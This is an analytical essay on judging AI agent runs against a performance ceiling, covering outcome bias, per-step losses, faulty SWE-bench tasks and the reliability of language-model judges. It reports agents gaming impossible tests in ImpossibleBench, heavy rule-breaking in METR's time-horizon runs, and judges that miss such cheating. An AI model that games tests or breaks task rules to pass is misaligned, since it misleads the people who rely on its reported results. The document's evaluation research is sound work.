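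Unequal budgets matter most when the team outperforms a solo agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs on constraint puzzles, but a single agent allowed as many revisions might have done just as well. The ten-box task had the same problem, where two agents with four openings each did no better than one agent with eight. To credit the second agent with an improvement, an evaluator would have to let the solo agent keep working until it had used as many tokens as the pair.

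Some of the improvement from the four extra instructions may also come from the agents writing more, which gives a model more space to work through the puzzle. With the instructions, the total amount of text rose by 43% because messages became longer, even though conversations became shorter, from 18.2 turns to 15.9. Sun and colleagues cite the shorter conversations to argue that the instructions didn't help merely by making the agents talk more.

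In the programming tasks, each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had up to 200. Khatua and colleagues found no improvement from a higher limit, so a shortage of actions is unlikely to explain the pairs' failures. According to the documentation, messages between agents use up to 20% of the token budget, but the paper's chart shows messages as a share of all the steps an agent takes. These shares can differ because a short message uses fewer tokens than a long edit.

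These success rates don't account for how quickly a team finishes, though speed is often the reason for dividing work that one agent could do alone. Suppose a solo agent succeeds 50% of the time and takes two hours, while a pair succeeds 25% of the time and takes one. If tests show whether an attempt worked, the pair can retry after a failure and still finish within two hours. If the attempts are independent, the pair's success rate rises to 1 − 0.75² = 43.75%, which removes most of its disadvantage. But two attempts by the pair take four hours of agent time, in which a solo agent could also try twice and succeed 75% of the time.

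## What goes wrong when trajectories are judged without a ceiling?

A trajectory records what an agent did and what happened next. It doesn't show what else could have happened, or how good the agent's options were when it chose. Evaluators who fill these gaps without a ceiling tend to criticize sound runs that were unlucky, praise poor runs that were lucky, call necessary steps wasteful, attribute failure at an impossible task to the agent's lack of ability, and credit skill for a success that should have been impossible under the task's constraints.

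### Unlucky runs and lucky ones

In the two-door task from the section on exact solutions, the best policy runs two of its three allowed tests, runs the third only if the first two results differ, and earns 0.78 on average. It still picks the wrong door in 10.4% of runs.

In 40 of every 1,000 runs, the first two tests both point to the wrong door. A third test couldn't have changed the agent's choice, because two of the three results would still have pointed to that door, and it would have lowered the agent's score by 0.05. An evaluator who knows where the prize was might mistakenly write that the agent relied on too little evidence and should have used its last test. In another 64 runs, the first two tests disagree and the third is wrong, so the agent has no tests left to use.

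An agent that guesses at once picks the right door half the time. When it does, it scores 1.00, which is more than the best policy can score, because that policy always runs at least two tests and each test lowers its score. If an evaluator pairs each guess with a run of the best policy, the guess scores higher in 55.2% of pairs. It wins whenever it is right, and also when both agents are wrong, because it ran no tests. An evaluator who counted these wins would rank the guesser first, although guessing scores only 0.50 on average.

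Decision researchers call this mistake outcome bias, which means judging a decision by its result instead of by the information available at the time. It could also affect agents that write themselves lessons after each run. *Lessons from Luck* (2026) describes a test in 256 simulated worlds, each with a more reliable and a less reliable tool for the same job. After a lucky success with the less reliable tool, carrying the written lesson forward changed the outcome's influence on the next decision by only about 0.002. *Lessons from Luck* cautions that this result doesn't rule out harm.

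### The loss at a single step

To separate decisions from luck, an evaluator can price each action. The loss at a step is the best value available before the action minus the best value still available after choosing it:

$$\ell_t = V(h_t) - Q(h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far, and $V(h_t)$ is the highest expected score the agent can still earn. $Q(h_t,a_t)$ is the highest expected score it can still earn after choosing action $a_t$ but before seeing the result. The loss is never negative, and it is zero for the best action.

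The expected losses add up to the shortfall. An action brings a reward $r_t$ and leads to a new history $h_{t+1}$. By the definition of $Q$, the average of $r_t + V(h_{t+1})$ is $Q(h_t,a_t)$, which equals $V(h_t) - \ell_t$. When we add this up over all the steps, each intermediate $V$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus and cancels. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \ell_t\Big] = V(h_0) - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

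The value at the start, $V(h_0)$, is the ceiling, and the last term is the agent's expected score.

| Policy in the two-door task | Costly decision | Loss | Share of runs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | Choosing without a test | 0.28 | 100% | 0.28 |
| Stop after one test | Choosing instead of testing again | 0.03 | 100% | 0.03 |
| Always run three tests | Third test after two that agree | 0.05 | 68% | 0.034 |
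| Best policy | None | 0 | – | 0 |

A run's score is the ceiling minus the run's losses, plus or minus luck. With a ceiling of 0.78, a lucky guess scores 0.78 − 0.28 + 0.50 = 1.00. A run that follows the best policy but in which both tests give misleading results scores 0.78 − 0 − 0.88 = −0.10. An evaluator with these figures would find fault with the guess but not with the unlucky run.

The method needs accurate values. An error of 0.05 in an evaluator's estimates of $V$ and $Q$ can hide the 0.03 that an agent loses by stopping after one test. For most real tasks, nobody has values that accurate. Evaluators can still rerun the agent many times to average out luck, but this doesn't show which decision lost the points.

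### Steps that look wasteful

In the two-door task, an agent that skips the second test loses 0.03 on average, even though that test gives the same answer as the first in 68% of runs. The log of such a run reads "test, left; test, left; choose left", which makes the second test look redundant. The test helps in the other 32% of runs, where it contradicts the first, and the agent can't know in advance which kind of run it is in. A third test after two matching answers looks just as redundant in the log, but it actually is redundant and loses the agent 0.05.

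In *LiveMCP-101*, Yin, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave agents 101 tasks that use real tools, such as compiling figures on YouTube videos into a spreadsheet. Each task has a plan that the researchers checked in at least three runs. The longest plan takes 15 tool calls, and a single round can hold several calls, yet agents kept improving when the researchers raised the limit from 15 to 25 rounds. Yin and colleagues conclude that agents spend many rounds on error recovery or redundant deliberation, and that they could be more efficient.

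Some of those rounds are surely waste. But the plans took about 120 hours of expert revision, and the experts could see what each version produced. The agents had to find a route on their own among 76 to 125 tools, many of them irrelevant. Part of the difference in length is therefore restriction cost. Measuring that part would require knowing the fewest steps an agent could expect to take without the plan, which nobody has computed.

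Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, looked for poor processes behind good results. They scored 1,136 successful runs on 47 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, comparing each run with other successful runs on the same task and checking whether the agent moved in an orderly way from reading code to editing and testing it. They labelled 122 runs, or 10.7%, "Lucky Passes":

| Type of "Lucky Pass" | Runs |
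|---|---|
| Repeated attempts until one worked | 42 |
| Partial fix that the tests didn't catch | 41 |
| Short run without any checking | 19 |
| Valid but unusual approach | 15 |
| Long, unfocused exploration | 5 |

The 41 partial fixes are good examples of poor work that earned full marks, but the 15 unusual approaches are not, since Sahoo and colleagues classify them as valid. Whether the 42 runs of repeated attempts were poor work depends on the task. If an attempt uses almost no resources and the agent can check the result, trying until something works may be close to the best policy, and it may succeed reliably without any luck. If tests are expensive or actions are irreversible, as Sahoo and colleagues worry, the same behaviour is poor. Their score doesn't penalize extra steps, so it can't distinguish the two cases.

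### Tasks that nobody could complete

On each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, an agent reads a description of a bug, changes the code, and passes if a set of hidden tests succeeds. By February 2026, the best score was 80.9%, only six points higher than half a year before. The missing 19 points could easily be mistaken for problems that models couldn't yet solve.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found that at least 59.4%, about 82, had faults that cause the tests to reject correct solutions. In 49 of these, the tests require details missing from the description. One set of tests requires a function called `get_annotation`, although a correct fix could use any name. In another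 26, the tests check for features beyond those described. For one of these problems, the description covers a single repair, but the tests check three.

If all 82 problems were impossible and the other 418 were solvable, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best model would then have been 2.7 points below the ceiling instead of 19.1. But the audit only suggests a ceiling of that kind, because OpenAI describes the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible". Let $p_i$ be the best chance that an honest agent has of passing faulty problem $i$. With the other 418 solvable, the ceiling is

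$$C = \frac{418 + \sum_{i=1}^{82} p_i}{500}$$

An agent might guess the right function name from the style of the surrounding code. If its best chance of guessing correctly averaged 20%, the ceiling would be 86.9%. The 59.4% doesn't generalize to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems for being hard to solve.

The ceiling also depends on what the agent may know beforehand. A policy that stored all 500 official fixes would score 100%, so the ceiling is lower only if the rules exclude knowledge of the answers. Developers seem to have broken that restriction by training on public code. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the official fix or exact wording from the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a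 later version of the software. So those 31 passes don't show that the problems were fair.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated pipeline with a final human check found that 200 of the tasks were broken (27.4%), while a panel of engineers found 249 (34.1%).

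If every broken task were impossible, the ceiling would be 72.6% by the pipeline's count and 65.9% by the engineers'. But a model had already scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks the pipeline counted as broken, or 105 of the 249 the engineers did. One reason is that some faults make a task easier. For about 69 tasks, the engineers most often named incomplete tests, which can let unfinished work pass. Counting all 69 as passable raises the ceiling only to 75.4%, so the model must have passed at least 36 other broken tasks. It may have guessed well or seen the code in training, or the engineers may have been too strict. Passing or failing a broken task is weak evidence of an agent's ability.

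### Successes that should be impossible

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built tasks with an honest ceiling of zero. They took problems from SWE-bench Verified and from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and changed the tests to contradict the description. They told agents to follow the description, so an agent could pass only by breaking its instructions. The security tasks of *ScopeBench*, described earlier, use the same idea.

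GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which the researchers had changed one expected result, and 54% of those in which they had added a test that contradicted an existing one. On an ordinary leaderboard, 76% would look like a strong result. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although newer Claude models passed less often than an older one. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's pass rate on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests from 92% to 1%, but changing the instructions did not significantly affect scores on the original puzzles.

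Zhong and colleagues checked the ceiling of zero for the SWE-bench tasks by running the altered tests on the official fix and on the unchanged code, and they discarded any task where either one passed. This shows that those two answers fail, but an honest agent could submit many others. If two tests require different results for the same input, no honest program can satisfy both. If only one expected result has changed, a vague task description might allow an honest solution that passes. OpenAI's audit found faulty descriptions and tests in the same collection of problems, so the ceiling for these tasks may be slightly above zero, though it is very unlikely to be anywhere near 76%.

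Rule-breaking can also distort a measurement when the tasks are possible. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and detected more rule-breaking than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR counts those runs:

| How METR counts runs that broke the rules | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
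| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Counting the runs as successes measures an agent that works without the rules, so the result can't be compared with a ceiling that includes them. Counting them as failures shows what the model achieved within the rules, but may underrate the model, which might have completed some of those tasks honestly. Leaving them out assumes that the remaining runs are typical, and it left METR with no data on several long tasks. The model's horizon with every rule enforced probably lies between 11.3 and 270 hours, too wide a range to be useful. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

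#### Three explanations for a score above the ceiling

When an agent scores above the ceiling, either the ceiling is wrong, the agent escaped a restriction, or it was lucky.

Luck is the easiest to check. A perfect agent's score in the two-door task has a standard deviation of 0.31 across runs, so its average over 100 runs has a standard deviation of about 0.03. About one in 20 perfect agents would average 0.83 or more over 100 runs, so an evaluator who tested 40 of them should expect about two to score that high. Luck could not plausibly produce an average of 0.83 over 10,000 runs.

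If more runs don't remove the excess, the evaluator should recheck the ceiling. It may be only a reference that a better plan could beat, like the planner's total in MASBench. An exact calculation can also be wrong if it makes a false assumption, such as that a test's errors are independent. If the ceiling is correct, the agent must have had information, time or actions that the calculation excluded, and the logs or training data may show where they came from. More than one explanation can apply, as seems to be the case with the 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro.

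A score below the ceiling doesn't show that an agent obeyed the rules. On the two-door task, an agent that would score 0.50 honestly could cheat to reach 0.70 and still be below the ceiling of 0.78.

### Can a language model judge the run?

Reading trajectories takes people a long time, so evaluators often use a language model as the judge. They usually check it by comparing its verdicts with people's. A common measure is Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Yin and colleagues compared their judge with experts on 30 tasks and report kappas above 0.85 for final results and above 0.78 for trajectories. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge applying explicit criteria to runs on a mobile phone agreed with people on 97.0% of tasks.

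Results are less consistent elsewhere. In *iOSWorld* (2026), kappa was as low as 0.64 for some annotators, and one alternative judge, GPT-5.4, systematically rejected runs that people had accepted. People also disagree with each other. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), annotators labelled 931 runs as successes or failures, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.4% of the time on average.

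Testing a judge by its agreement with people can't reveal errors that people make too. If annotators blame the agent for unlucky runs, a judge that does the same will score well. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) avoided human labels by simulating a customer-support desk. A script produced 100 correct runs, and Mohammadi made 300 faulty ones, each by inserting a single fault into a copy of a correct run. The judges received the written procedure the agent should follow, but not the script's run for comparison.

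A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 33 of the 100 correct runs. When the same model saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged none of them. It also caught all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, such as a refund without the required eligibility check, but it missed 41 of the 50 runs in which the reply contained an invented promise. A smaller model caught 99% of all faults but also flagged every correct run. The simulation is deterministic, so these results can't show whether a judge would blame an agent for bad luck.

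Other studies show how easily something besides the quality of the decisions can sway a judge:

- *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) gave two judges the same database transfer, and both confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived. The judge that had also received a false warning beforehand failed the run anyway.
- *BabelJudge* (2026) warns that judges may prefer a longer trajectory even if the extra steps add nothing. That is the reverse of calling necessary steps wasteful.
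- In *Deterministic Decisions for High-Stakes AI* (2026), a judge gave its highest rank to the decision policy with the worst results. That policy recommended too many interventions, in long and confident prose.

Judges can miss rule-breaking that a known ceiling would reveal. Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to find the rule-breaking in runs that had passed impossible tasks. The models caught 86% to 89% of cases on the programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the larger SWE-bench tasks. An evaluator who knew that the honest ceiling was zero could have flagged all of those runs without reading them.

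#### Matching against a reference run

Some evaluators compare a trajectory with a reference instead of asking a judge. *AuditKIT* (2026) points out that this measures how closely an agent followed the reference, and that a run can depart from it and still be correct. *DynSTEER* (2026) adds that a single reference path penalises legitimate exploration. In *DynamicMCPBench* (2026), 15.5% of 4,651 checkpoints accept at least two interchangeable tools. If these were spread at random, 57% of tasks with five checkpoints would have more than one valid route.

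Sahoo and colleagues allow for this by merging several successful runs into one reference. But choosing runs by their success also keeps those that succeeded by luck. Suppose half of the runs on the two-door task come from an agent that guesses and half from the best policy. After the evaluator discards every run that ended at the wrong door, 36% of the remaining runs are still from the guessing agent. An evaluator who built a reference from them would be treating guessing as a sound approach.

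None of these studies gave a judge the optimal policy or the value of each possible action, though *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) comes closest to asking about a ceiling, because its judges must say at every step whether the agent's current subgoal was feasible. It therefore remains unclear whether a judge that knew the optimum would stop penalizing agents for bad luck and crediting them for good luck. Researchers could test this easily with the two-door task by showing a judge runs from the four policies in the loss table, with and without the values, and comparing its verdicts with the true losses.

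### Acts that are wrong whatever the ceiling

Evaluators can tell that an agent's worst acts are wrong without knowing the ceiling. An agent that deceives a customer or crosses a stated boundary has done wrong whether the best honest score was 10% or 100%. Mohammadi's judge, for example, needed only the written procedure to find refunds made without an eligibility check. A low ceiling doesn't excuse the agent either, since it could have reported that the task was impossible.

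A ceiling still helps developers notice such acts and decide what to change. A developer who sees a 54% pass rate may try to raise it, but if the tasks have a ceiling of zero, that means training the agent to break more rules. Zhong and colleagues instead gave agents a way to stop and ask for human help. With that option, GPT-5's pass rate on the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, which is an improvement on those tasks.
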